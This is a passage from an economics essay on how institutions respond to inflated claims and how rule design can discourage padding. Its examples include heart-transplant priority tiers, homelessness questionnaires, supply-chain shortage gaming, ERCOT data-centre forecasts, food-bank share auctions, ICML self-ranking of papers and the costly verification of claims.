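Doctors probably did use more balloon pumps, though some of the increase may come from how the study defined its groups. When stable patients with implanted pumps drop out of the urgent tiers, the share of the remaining patients on balloon pumps rises even if doctors insert no more of them. For this alone to raise the share from 12% to 42%, 71 of every 100 patients would have had to leave the group.

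They may have done so because their patients were sicker, because the pump was good treatment, or because it moved the patient up the list. The last explanation seems strongest for people with restrictive or hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or congenital heart disease. Before the reform, critics had worried that the new tiers relied on treatments that generally don't help people with these conditions. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* found that most of these patients joined the list in tier 4 but tended to be in tier 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps. Some may have deteriorated while waiting, but the pattern suggests that doctors used at least some of the pumps to gain priority.

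If so, the doctors' reports were true, because the patients really were on pumps, but those patients underwent an invasive procedure to get higher priority. A receiver who rewards treatments because they are harder to fake than descriptions may therefore cause more treatment, some of it unnecessary.

After the reform, urgent patients waited a much shorter time, so they had less time in which to die. The fall in mortality therefore does not show whether they were less ill than before. Mortality divided by waiting time was about 0.27% a day before the reform and 0.37% after it, which gives no sign that the later patients were healthier. This comparison is crude because the risk may be highest in the first few days.

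#### Asking for an exception

Relabelling is easier to see in exception requests, in which a centre argues that a patient who does not meet a tier's standard criteria is as urgent as those who do. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, the reform should have reduced these requests because it added the most common reasons for them to the standard criteria. Instead, exceptions rose to about 30 to 40% of listings. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that regional boards approve over 95% of requests and that centres succeed on appeal with most of the rest. The boards review requests retrospectively, so some patients receive a heart before the board decides whether they qualify.

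Exceptions are also common among children. *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* reports that centres listed 388 of 1,108 children (35%) by exception, and that the national board approved nearly all the requests that followed its guidance.

Adults with exceptions have lower mortality on the heart transplant waiting list than those who meet the standard criteria, which suggests that centres overstate their urgency. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that, between November 2018 and the end of 2022, patients with exceptions had lower mortality than others in tiers 1 and 2 but higher mortality in tiers 3 and 4. Those in the top two tiers still died at a rate closer to their own tier's than to the much lower rates in the tiers below, so moving them to another tier would have made the ranking less accurate.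 By this measure, the exceptions put patients in roughly the right tier, even if some requests exaggerated.

A board that approves over 95% of requests is hardly discounting them, so discounting doesn't explain the growth in exceptions. Competition between centres could be enough to cause it without discounting, because patients at a centre that uses only the standard criteria fall behind those at centres that ask for more. Medicare plans that code lightly face similar pressure from rivals.

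### A questionnaire about homelessness

Heart patients have test results, but many American communities used to rank homeless people for housing mainly by what those people said about themselves. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had urged communities to assess who most needed help, and the VI-SPDAT questionnaire became a leading way to do it, according to the National Alliance to End Homelessness' *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (2022).

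The questionnaire gives points for particular answers. OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), the version for single adults, gives a point to anyone aged 60 or over. Its first question asks where the person sleeps most often, and any answer other than a shelter, transitional housing or a safe haven also earns a point. Bitfocus' *VI-SPDAT Training* (2021) explains that people answer yes, no or with one word, or refuse to answer. A score of 8 or more made a single adult eligible for permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term home with support services. Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that communities appeared to follow the scores when matching people to housing.

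Honest people can easily score too low on such a form, since they may not want to tell a stranger about an addiction or a mental illness. Suppose three people apply:

- Rosa's full answers would score 9, but she keeps two of them private and scores 7.
- Ben has the same needs, answers everything and scores 9.
- Carl's true score is 7, but a caseworker tells him beforehand which answers count, and he scores 8.

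Ben and Carl qualify. Rosa does not, although she needs housing more than Carl does. If the community suspects coaching and raises the bar to 9, it excludes Carl but leaves Rosa even further from qualifying. It also excludes anyone who honestly scored 8. Any discount would have the same problem, because it treats every report as too high when some are too low.

Coaching can also make the scores more accurate. Rosa would have scored 9 and qualified if a caseworker had persuaded her to mention the two things she left out. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a caseworker helped a client speak openly or exaggerate. Banning help with the form would stop both, and would probably hurt wary people like Rosa most.

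In December 2020 the tool's creators announced that they were phasing it out. Around the same time, HUD began a project on racial equity in how communities assess homeless people. HUD's *Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System*, about King County in Washington State, records concerns about the questionnaire's accuracy, reliability and racial bias. Such a bias could arise if one group had more reason to distrust the interviewer and answered more warily, or if the questions fit one group's experience better than another's. These concerns are more about unreliable and unfair scores than about inflated answers.

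A community could instead rank people using administrative records, such as hospital admissions. Rosa would not have to disclose anything to an interviewer, and Carl's coaching would no longer help him. But a seriously ill person who had avoided hospitals would have few records and might rank below a less needy person who had been hospitalized often.

### Ordering more than you need

Businesses face the same problem when a supplier runs short. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang analysed *shortage gaming*, in which buyers order more than they need because they expect the supplier to fill only part of each order.

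Suppose a factory has 80 units and ten shops each need 10. If the factory divides its stock in proportion to the orders and every shop orders 10, each gets 8. A shop that orders 12.9 while the others order 10 gets the full 10 it needs, and the other nine get 7.8 each. If every shop orders 12.9, they all get 8 again, but a shop that went back to ordering 10 would get only 6.3. Under some other allocation rules, a shop gains nothing by inflating its order.

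This is Case 1 without any overclaimers. Orders now total 129 units, although the shops need only 100. If the factory takes the orders at face value and expands production, it also bears the cost of 29 units that nobody wants. The risk of excess stock would restrain shops if they had to pay for everything they ordered, but little stops them from ordering more if they can cancel for free.

### Forecasts for chip-making machines

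The best evidence of both inflating and discounting comes from the supply chain for chip-making equipment. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) followed 3,031 orders that one of the largest chip makers placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The machines cost $1.4 million on average. The chip maker sent suppliers forecasts, or "soft orders", which it could change or cancel, and usually placed a firm order only three to six months before delivery. Production took longer than that, so a supplier had to start work based on a forecast to deliver on time.

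An idle machine ties up money, so the chip maker preferred to postpone a delivery rather than receive a machine early. But a late machine could cost more than $100,000 an hour. If the company feared that suppliers would wait for a firm order, it could inflate its forecast to try to secure enough of their capacity. Suppliers that knew this had more reason to wait. Terwiesch and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating but each is tempted not to.

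The chip maker cancelled about 47% of its soft orders. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues estimated from a supplier's behaviour that it regarded a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, and holding stock as about three times as costly as a delay. Even ignoring the cost of holding stock, such a supplier should wait once the chance of cancellation exceeds one in three, so waiting was a sensible response to the chip maker's cancellation rate.

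#### How suppliers responded

Terwiesch and colleagues found that suppliers delivered later when the chip maker's forecasts had been unreliable. For each month that the chip maker moved an order's delivery date, the order took about a quarter of a month longer. Delivery was also slower when the chip maker had a history of moving dates on other orders.

Cancellations had a similar effect, with each percentage-point rise in the recent cancellation rate adding 1.6 days on average. The effect was much stronger when the industry was booming. Suppliers then had other customers to serve and more to lose by being wrong, and they in effect gave the chip maker's word less weight. By the study's estimates, a 10-point rise in the cancellation rate reduced the rate at which suppliers completed orders by about 5% in a slow market and 25% in a boom.

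#### How the chip maker responded

The chip maker in turn cancelled more soft orders with suppliers that had recently delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues misread their own estimate when they say that a week's delay raised the likelihood of cancellation by 19 percentage points. The 0.19 is a coefficient in a logit model, so it multiplies the odds of cancellation by about 1.2, which would raise a cancellation rate of 47% by about 5 percentage points. The unit is also probably a month rather than a week, because the paper gives the variable's average as 0.14 months.

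Whether the loop would grow depends on the unit of lateness. If the cancellation rate rises by 1 percentage point, a delivery takes about 1.6 days longer. If the coefficient applies to months of lateness, that delay raises the cancellation rate by a further 0.25 points, and the effect soon dies out. If it applies to weeks, the further rise is about 1.1 points, and the loop sustains itself. This calculation counts only one late delivery. A supplier that delivered several machines late would provoke a larger response, because the study adds up all the delays of the previous six months.

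Terwiesch and colleagues interpret the behaviour as tit for tat, with each side punishing the other for letting it down. The chip maker may instead have been protecting itself, by forecasting orders for extra machines from suppliers it expected to be late. Either motive would lead to more cancelled forecasts, so the data cannot distinguish them. A cancelled order doesn't prove exaggeration either, because the chip maker might honestly have expected to need the machine until demand fell or its existing machines became more productive.

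The two effects could also have a common cause. A supplier struggling with a new kind of machine might deliver late, and the chip maker might cancel orders because it was unsure when it could use the machine. The study controls for newer technology, price and market conditions, but it is observational. It also covers a single powerful buyer in a fast-changing industry, with only one supplier for each machine. Even so, it measures both how receivers respond to unreliable reports and how the reporter responds to poor treatment, unlike the evidence from Medicare, grades and transplants.

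Long relationships can make honesty worthwhile. Ren (2003), in *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, found that truthful forecasting is more likely to last when the industry is stable, firms value the relationship and exaggeration is easy to detect. The chip industry was very unstable, and suppliers could not tell whether a cancellation was due to a real change in demand. The chip maker later redesigned its forecasts as ranges, such as 5 to 10 machines in a year. A range is less precise, so the chip maker has to revise it less often.

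### Data centres in Texas

A discount gives reporters less reason to inflate if it does not reduce what they receive. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's power grid, has to plan for data centres that may never open. In 2025 it distinguished requests with a signed contract and a financial commitment from those backed only by an "officer letter", in which an executive of the local utility vouched for the project. Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, gives the example of a data centre that requests 100 megawatts (MW) with only an officer letter:

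100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW

Both factors were based on past projects. Of the officer-letter projects due to open in 2024, 55.4% were receiving power by February 2025. At their peak, data centres that opened between 2022 and 2024 had used an average of 49.8% of the power they had requested. These requests came before the 2025 adjustment, so the adjustment can't have caused the gap. The state's utility regulator approved the method on 5 June 2025.

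A developer with only an officer letter would have had to request 362 MW for ERCOT to count 100 MW. But ERCOT used the 27.6 MW figure to plan power lines, and did not tell the developer to draw only that much. The developer might still lose if ERCOT planned too few lines, but that loss is distant and shared, unlike Ana's two missing hours. A developer could also get the full 100 MW counted by signing a contract, because the transmission forecast included contracted projects in full.

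ERCOT could still discount requests more heavily if developers inflated them further. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) states that ERCOT will update the factors as new projects open. If every developer doubled its request but used the same amount of power, the share used would fall from 49.8% to 24.9%, and ERCOT would eventually halve the share of each request that it counts. Developers would have little reason to respond by doubling their requests again.

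By April 2026, utilities' information on large projects had pushed ERCOT's preliminary forecast of peak demand in 2032 to 367,790 MW, more than four times the record of 85,508 MW, Utility Dive reported. ERCOT thought this was too high. Its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave the regulator two options. One would again scale down requests according to how many past projects had opened. The other would count large projects using "Batch Zero", a new process that sorts them by how far they have advanced. ERCOT preferred the second, and the regulator chose it on 18 June (ERCOT, 2026).

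Batch Zero also weakens the contrast with the town, because ERCOT will use it to decide how much power some projects can draw. According to the *PUCT Report* (2026), ERCOT will study these projects together and divide the available transmission capacity among them, setting an amount for each project in each of the first six years. Developers who expect to receive less than they request now have a more direct reason to ask for too much, especially if larger requests bring larger allocations.

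Exaggerating has also become more expensive. Developers whose projects ERCOT will study must show that they control the site, post financial security and sign a notarised statement, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). Of the more than 438,000 MW of requests it was tracking, ERCOT expected just over 100,000 MW to qualify for the batch. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a further round of verification for data centres, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

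## Limiting what a report can claim

Texas has made large requests for power more expensive. Another way to discourage padding is to use a rule that gives people nothing extra for a larger request. Honest people then also have no discount to make up for.

### Filling small requests first

Suppose three residents need 2, 5 and 9 hours of help and the agent has 12. Under the *uniform rule*, the agent gives each resident what they ask for, up to a common cap, and sets the cap so that all 12 hours are used. Here the cap is 5, so truthful residents get 2, 5 and 5.

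| Rule | Truthful residents get | The third resident can get 9 by asking for | The other two then get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional cut | 1.5, 3.75 and 6.75 | 21 | 0.86 and 2.14 |
| Equal subtraction | 0.67, 3.67 and 7.67 | 11 | 0 and 3 |
| Uniform rule | 2, 5 and 5 | No request works | 2 and 5 |

A need-seeking resident whose request is below the cap already gets exactly what they want. A resident whose request is above the cap cannot raise the cap by asking for more, because it depends only on the stock, the smaller requests and the number of people left to share the rest. If they ask for less than the cap, they get fewer hours. Telling the truth is therefore best whatever the others report, a property economists call *strategy-proofness*.

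Sprumont introduced the uniform rule to this branch of economics in 1991 (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2024, *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule*). The proportional rule is not strategy-proof, as *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) notes. There seem to be few alternatives to the uniform rule. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, studies how to divide a fixed total when any limits on the split treat everyone alike. For groups of two to six people, a version of the uniform rule is the only rule that wastes nothing, treats people symmetrically and is strategy-proof. For larger groups, Chen's proof also requires that people's shares depend on their own preferences only through the amount they want most.

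The 9-hour cap in the original example of ten reports was the uniform rule, so Ana had no reason to inflate her claim. But the two overclaimers also got 9 hours. The rule makes it safe for people to say how much they want, and some want more than they need. If all ten residents were more-seeking, each would get 8 hours, the same as if the agent had not asked.

The uniform rule is also hard on people with great needs. In the smaller example, the resident who needs 9 hours bears the whole 4-hour shortage. If harm is the square of each resident's shortfall, total harm is 16 under the uniform rule and 6.9 under a proportional cut of truthful requests. Once the agent has seen truthful requests, it may want to move some hours to the neediest resident. If residents expect this, they have a reason to inflate again, so the agent must commit to the uniform rule, just as it must with Frankel and Kartik's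 flatter rules.

The agent can safely give some people a higher cap for reasons they cannot influence, such as age. If the third resident's cap were twice the others', the three would get 2, 3.33 and 6.67 hours, and none of them could gain by misreporting. But the agent has to know who deserves a higher cap before anyone reports.

### Testing the rule on shops

The uniform rule has a natural use when shops pad their orders during a shortage. In *An equilibrium analysis of linear, proportional and uniform allocation*, Lariviere and Cachon trace this padding to both proportional cuts and equal subtractions. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, Cachon and Lariviere (1999) show that some rules lead shops to order exactly what they need, but no such rule maximises the shops' total profits. The shop that needs 9 units might have earned more from an extra unit than the shop that needs 5.

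Gürbüz, a supply-chain researcher, worked with Spiliotopoulou and Donohue to test the three rules in laboratories in Amsterdam and Tilburg. Participants acted as shops that lost sales if they stocked too little and were left with unsold goods if they stocked too much. They ordered their true demand 45% of the time under the uniform rule and less than 10% of the time under each of the others. Under the uniform rule, their orders were also closer to their true demand on average, and the stock was put to better use.

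This comes close to the experiment that could separate compensation from greed, because the participants wanted a particular amount. When they expected a surplus that the supplier would also share out, many ordered less than they needed. Most participants either told the truth or adjusted in both directions, as people do when they are trying to offset a rule, and few consistently inflated or deflated their orders. But ordering stock in a game carries less moral weight than telling a caseworker about an illness, so the results may overstate how readily Ana would inflate.

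Even under the uniform rule, more than half of the orders were untruthful, although ordering truthfully was the best strategy. Participants padded orders when they feared a shortage, and by Gürbüz's account the deviations grew as participants learned that others were padding too. An agent that adopts the rule would have to convince residents that padding is pointless, which may be difficult if they are used to having their claims discounted.

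The rule can also fail when people care what others get. Cho and Tang (2014) report that it stops padding among shops with separate markets but may not when two shops compete for the same customers. Suppose one shop wants 5 units, its rival wants 9 and the supplier has 12. Truthful orders give them 5 and 7. If the first shop orders 6, they get 6 each, and the first shop may benefit from the extra unit because its rival has one fewer to sell.

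### Medians and final offers

Sometimes several people report on the same need. Suppose five caseworkers visit Ana and recommend 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 hours, and each wants the agent's decision to be as close as possible to their own figure. If the agent takes the average, Ana gets 10 hours, but the caseworker who favours 12 can raise that to 12 by writing 22. If the agent takes the median, or middle recommendation, writing 22 changes nothing. That caseworker can move the median only by writing a number below 10, which would lower it.

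Hervé Moulin (1980), in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness*, showed that an agent can include fixed numbers alongside the reports when taking the median, and still nobody gains by misstating their preferred figure. No other kind of rule that uses only people's reported preferred figures and treats everyone alike has this property. A sceptical agent could therefore add two imaginary recommendations of 6 hours. The median of all seven numbers is 9, so the agent has in effect applied a discount, and no caseworker can offset it by exaggerating.

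When many honest people make independent errors that follow a bell curve, a median needs about 57% more reports than an average to be equally precise. Three of the five caseworkers could also control the median by agreeing on a number. And a median doesn't help when only Ana can judge her need, because hers is the only report.

An arbitrator who settles a dispute by splitting the difference also rewards extreme demands. If the town's budget office offers 8 hours, Ana can get 10 by asking for 12, and a neighbour who wants more can get 14 by asking for 20. In *final-offer arbitration*, which American baseball uses for some salary disputes, the arbitrator must choose one of the two offers unchanged. An arbitrator who thinks 10 hours is right will choose a request for 11 over an offer of 8, but the offer of 8 over a request for 20.

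The two sides may still make extreme offers if they are unsure what the arbitrator thinks. Suppose the arbitrator's view is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 14 hours. Suppose also that the neighbour wants as many hours as possible and the office wants to give as few as possible. In equilibrium the neighbour asks for 14 and the office offers 6. The arbitrator then has to impose one of these, even if 10 hours would be right.

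Ana wants exactly 10 hours, but she has a reason to ask for slightly less, because a lower request is more likely to win. If the office offers 6 and her loss grows with the square of the gap between what she gets and 10, her best request is about 9.4. So final offers can reverse an honest person's incentive to pad, though they also leave her at risk of getting only 6.

### A budget for many claims

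An agent that makes many decisions about the same person can limit how often that person claims a great need. Suppose Ana's neighbour has an urgent need in a quarter of all weeks, and the agent knows this rate but not which weeks are urgent. If nothing limited these claims, a neighbour who always wants more help would say "urgent" every week. The agent can allow exactly ten "urgent" claims in 40 weeks. The neighbour then does best by using them in the weeks when help is worth most.

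In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that such budgets can bring the outcome as close as one likes to an efficient one if they cover enough similar, independent decisions. With few decisions, the share of weeks that are urgent can, by chance, differ widely from the share the budget allows. A resident with 13 urgent weeks would have to call three of them ordinary, and one with seven would have to call three ordinary weeks urgent. Even a resident who is as truthful as the budget allows would mislabel about 16% of weeks on average if the budget covered four weeks, 5% if it covered 40 and less than 2% if it covered 400.

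The result also requires the agent to know the right rate. If someone is urgently ill in half of all weeks, a budget that assumes a quarter covers only half of those weeks, just as Harvard's limit on As may leave an exceptionally strong class with too few. Illness also tends to come in runs, so the weeks are less independent. And residents have to decide whether to save a claim before they know how bad next month will be.

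#### Shares for food banks

Food banks have used a more flexible kind of budget for two decades. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the switch to this kind of budget at Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to 210 regional food banks in the United States. Until 2005, the charity offered each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue, which was ordered by local poverty and how much food each food bank had already received. But it knew little about the three-quarters of food banks' supplies that came from elsewhere. For example, it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

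Feeding America now gives each food bank a budget of *shares*, an internal currency, using a formula based on local poverty. Food banks bid for truckloads in sealed auctions, and the highest bidder pays its bid. Every night the charity redistributes the spent shares using the same formula. A food bank with 1,000 shares could bid 900 for a load of cereal or 300 for each of three other loads, but not 900 for every load. The auctions still ran twice a day in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

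The bids revealed differences that had not counted in the queue. Between 2005 and 2011 a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Prendergast divided food banks into those that mostly bought expensive food and those that mostly bought cheap food, and he took buying mostly cheap food as a sign that a food bank had little from other sources. The second group received 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than an equal division would have given them. They could get more of both partly because better-supplied food banks left some of their shares unspent, which kept prices down.

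Supply also rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year, up from a total of 200 to 220 million pounds a year before the change. Food banks contributed about 12 million pounds a year by auctioning food they already had. Chicago Booth Magazine's *How Do You Help Food Banks Get Exactly the Food They Need?* quotes Prendergast as saying that the market feeds an extra 60,000 people a day. He helped design the system, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the growth the auctions caused. There is stronger evidence that the auctions moved food to places that valued it more.

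The bids are not literally truthful. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) shows that someone bidding money in an auction where winners pay their own bid can safely bid a little less than the item is worth to them. Prendergast wanted winners to pay the second-highest bid, which would have reduced such calculations, but others on the design committee preferred the clarity of paying what you bid. The system can work without exact honesty, as long as food banks bid more for what they need more.

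Smaller food banks had worried about losing out, so Feeding America let them borrow shares and bid jointly for part of a truckload. Between 2008 and 2011, about 11% of winning bids used borrowed shares. An appeals committee could grant extra shares for needs that the formula missed, but no food bank ever asked it to.

The way a food bank spends its shares shows what kind of food it needs most, while the poverty formula determines how much it can buy overall. If food banks reported their own poverty figures, they would have a reason to inflate them. Prendergast also attributes the system's success to unusual conditions. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, and food banks expect to take part indefinitely, so one that loses an auction can wait for the next. But Ana may not be able to wait if she falls ill just after spending her budget.

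### Ranking one's own papers

Someone ranking a set of items can't exaggerate the quality of all of them, because one has to come last. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2022) applies this idea to machine-learning conferences, where reviewers' scores are unreliable and authors often submit several papers. In Su's *Isotonic Mechanism*, authors rank their own papers, and the conference then adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit the ranking with the smallest possible sum of squared changes.

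Suppose an author's four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranked the third paper above the second. The conference replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. Averaging leaves the total at 22, so no ranking can raise all of an author's scores.

An author could still lie about the order. Su proved that authors do best by telling the truth if each extra point is worth at least as much to them as the last. A false ranking tends to pull scores together, and an author who mainly values outstanding papers would rather have an 8 and a 5 than two 6.5s. But lying can help an author who just wants papers accepted. If the conference accepts anything that scores at least 6, an author who expects an 8 and a 5 can rank the weaker paper first, turn both scores into 6.5 and get both papers in.

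In *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) recognise that extra points hardly improve a paper's chance of acceptance once it is safely above the bar. They propose using rankings to choose award winners, because data from two leading conferences suggest that the chance of an award rises ever faster with the score. If each author can nominate only one paper, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that a higher score never makes the author worse off.

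#### Trials at a conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried self-ranking in 2023. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 papers. They had promised that the rankings would not affect any decision. To test the mechanism, they picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score to fit the author's ranking and compared the result with the average score from the paper's other reviews. The adjusted scores were closer to this average than the original scores were.

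Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rejoinder* that the average squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each. Authors also seemed to know things that reviewers missed. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the papers authors ranked highest later received about twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest.

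These rankings had no consequences, so the trial showed that authors have useful knowledge but not that they would share it when it could affect acceptance. Only 59.4% of authors said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it counted. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, warn that the proof assumes a single conference and that authors could learn to game the rankings by trying different strategies from year to year. They also object that authors with more papers benefit more.

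Only 24.3% of authors at ICML 2023 had submitted more than one paper, but 77% of papers had at least one such author. In their rejoinder, Su and colleagues suggest splitting long lists by topic, which would spread the benefit more evenly and still reduce the average squared error by about 21%.

ICML began using rankings in earnest in 2026, though cautiously. Organisers tell the people overseeing reviews the size of the gap between a paper's original and adjusted scores, but not its direction, and leave them to decide whether to look again. The author who falsely turned an 8 and a 5 into two 6.5s would be taking a risk, because both papers would show a gap of 1.5 and might attract extra scrutiny. To combine co-authors' rankings, ICML averages the adjusted scores. Averaging reduced errors the most in the earlier trials, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee truthfulness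 in general. They expected to report results from the 2026 conference later in the year.

A ranking also cannot show how good an author's papers are overall. Someone with four excellent papers and someone with four poor ones can submit the same ranking, and only the reviewers' scores tell them apart. Likewise, Ana could rank washing above shopping and shopping above company, but the agent would still have to find out how many hours she needs.

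### Putting everyone on the same scale

Unlike rankings, ratings can show how much better one option is than another. To stop people from inflating all their ratings, a receiver can *normalise* them by putting each person's ratings on a common scale. One method sets everybody's lowest rating to 0 and highest to 1. Another, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), gives each person's ratings the same variance. They aim to give different people, or different moral theories, an equal say, which is a broader purpose than preventing exaggeration.

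Suppose the town has some spare hours and can use them for cleaning, a shopping service or a lunch club. It chooses the option with the highest total rating from Ana and her neighbour Ben.

| Ratings | Cleaning | Shopping | Lunch club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 0 |

Shopping wins, but if Ana multiplied all her ratings by ten, cleaning would win by 102 to 70. Either kind of normalisation would make shopping win again, because it turns 100, 60 and 0 into the same numbers as 10, 6 and 0.

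But Ana can still gain by changing how her ratings compare with one another. If she reports 10, 0 and 0, cleaning beats shopping 12 to 10, and it also wins under both kinds of normalisation. By their true ratings, the winning option is then worth 10 to Ana instead of 6, and 2 to Ben instead of 10.

Such a distortion is riskier when Ana does not know what others will say. Hartman and colleagues study a rule that gives each of several items to whoever reports the highest value for it. If reported values can add up to any total, claiming the maximum for everything can help a person and never hurts them. If everyone's values must add up to the same total, raising one means lowering another. With at least three items, no lie is then safe for someone who knows nothing about the other reports.

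Knowing one other person's report can be enough to make a lie safe. Suppose Ana knows that a neighbour will outbid her for every item except one, which the neighbour does not want. She can safely put all her points on that item, because she would have lost the others anyway.

Normalisation also removes real differences in how much people need something. Suppose Ana's ratings of 100, 60 and 0 are true because she is seriously ill, while Ben would only find the help convenient. Cleaning would then do more good in total, by 102 to 70, but the agent scales down her ratings and chooses shopping. The agent would receive the same ratings if she were exaggerating tenfold, so unless it has other evidence of how ill she is, any correction for exaggeration will also discount her real need.

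## Checking claims and judging reporters by their record

The agent could get better evidence of Ana's illness by sending someone to visit her. If the visit confirms that she needs 10 hours, the agent can credit her claim in full whatever her neighbours have written, so she has no discount to offset. But visits cost money, so the agent will want to check only a few claims and rely on the threat of a check to keep the other claimants honest.

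### How often to check

Take an overclaimer who needs 5 hours and reports 15. If nobody checks, the false claim brings 10 extra hours. If a check exposes it, suppose the agent gives the resident the 5 hours they need and deducts a penalty of *F* hours from their help over the following months. When the agent checks a share *p* of claims, lying stops paying once

*p* × (10 + *F*) > 10

The left side is the overclaimer's expected loss from detection, and the right side is the gain from an undetected lie. The table also assumes that one check in twenty wrongly identifies an honest resident as a liar.

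| Penalty, besides losing the extra hours | Share of claims the agent must check | Average loss to an honest resident from mistaken penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | None |
| 10 hours | 50% | 0.25 hours |
| 40 hours | 20% | 0.40 hours |
| 90 hours | 10% | 0.45 hours |

Without a penalty, overclaiming carries no risk. Heavier penalties reduce the number of visits needed but make the agent's mistakes more harmful. With a 90-hour penalty, an honest resident who needs 10 hours of help a week has a 1 in 200 chance of losing nine weeks of it.

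Checks also work poorly alongside a discount, because a visitor would catch Ana inflating her claim to offset the discount. An agent that starts punishing false claims therefore has to stop discounting true ones, and residents have to know that it has stopped.

### One place and several claimants

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, studied how to use checks when several people want one indivisible thing, such as a grant or a new hospital. Nobody pays for it, and the receiver can check any claim at a cost. They proved that the best rule names a favoured claimant in advance and sets a threshold. If nobody else's claim clears the threshold, the favoured claimant wins without a check. Otherwise the receiver checks the claim that is highest after subtracting the cost of checking it, and that claimant wins if the claim is true.

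Suppose Ana and Ben both want the town's one place at a day centre. The place could do either of them anything from 0 to 20 points of good, all equally likely, and a check uses up 2.5 points. If Ana is the favoured claimant, the threshold for Ben is a claim of 10. If he claims exactly 10, the agent would do equally well either way. Giving Ana the place without a check is worth 10 points on average. Checking the higher of the two claims is worth 12.5 points on average, or 10 after subtracting the 2.5 for the check.

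Neither Ana nor Ben can gain by lying. When Ben claims 10 or less, Ana gets the place whatever she says. When he claims more, the agent checks whichever claim is higher, so a false claim cannot win. The rule is worth 11.7 points to the town on average, after subtracting the points lost to checks, compared with 10.8 for always checking the higher claim and 10 for a lottery.

Ben may find this unfair, since Ana gets the place even if it would benefit him by 9 points and her by only 1. But the favoured claimant can still lose. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, the favoured claimant wins only slightly more than 1% of the time, because the rival is very easy to check and nearly always clears the threshold.

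Other things being equal, the receiver should favour whoever is hardest to check, because it checks the favoured person least often. This gives claimants a reason to make themselves hard to check. A resident who keeps no medical records could gain an advantage over one who keeps them carefully. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that a receiver may need to change the rule where claimants can influence how hard they are to check.

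Fines reduce the number of checks here too. If a liar pays a fine worth as much as the prize, the receiver needs to make only half as many checks. Checking then costs less overall, and the threshold in the example falls from 10 to about 7.1, so Ben has a better chance of being considered.

#### Checking part of a claim

Sometimes a check can verify only part of a claim. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, reproduced this problem in a laboratory with two cards, each worth between 1 and 9. The sender saw both cards, could lie about them, and always wanted the receiver to accept the hand. The receiver could look at only one card, and did best by accepting hands that totalled at least 11 and rejecting the rest.

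In theory, the receiver should look at the card with the higher claimed value and accept if the claim is true and the card is at least a 7. Of the 81 possible hands, this rule wrongly accepts 12 and wrongly rejects three. Senders did not behave exactly as predicted, but checking the higher claim was still close to the best response to their behavior. Receivers did about equally well when senders chose which card to show.

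The three good hands that the rule rejects are 5 and 6, 6 and 5, and 6 and 6. In the town, these would be people with two moderate problems that add up to a serious need, though neither looks alarming by itself.

### Why promised checks may not happen

If the threat of checks works perfectly, every claim is true and the visits find no exaggeration. The agent will then be tempted to spend the money for visits on home help instead, and residents who expect this will start to exaggerate.

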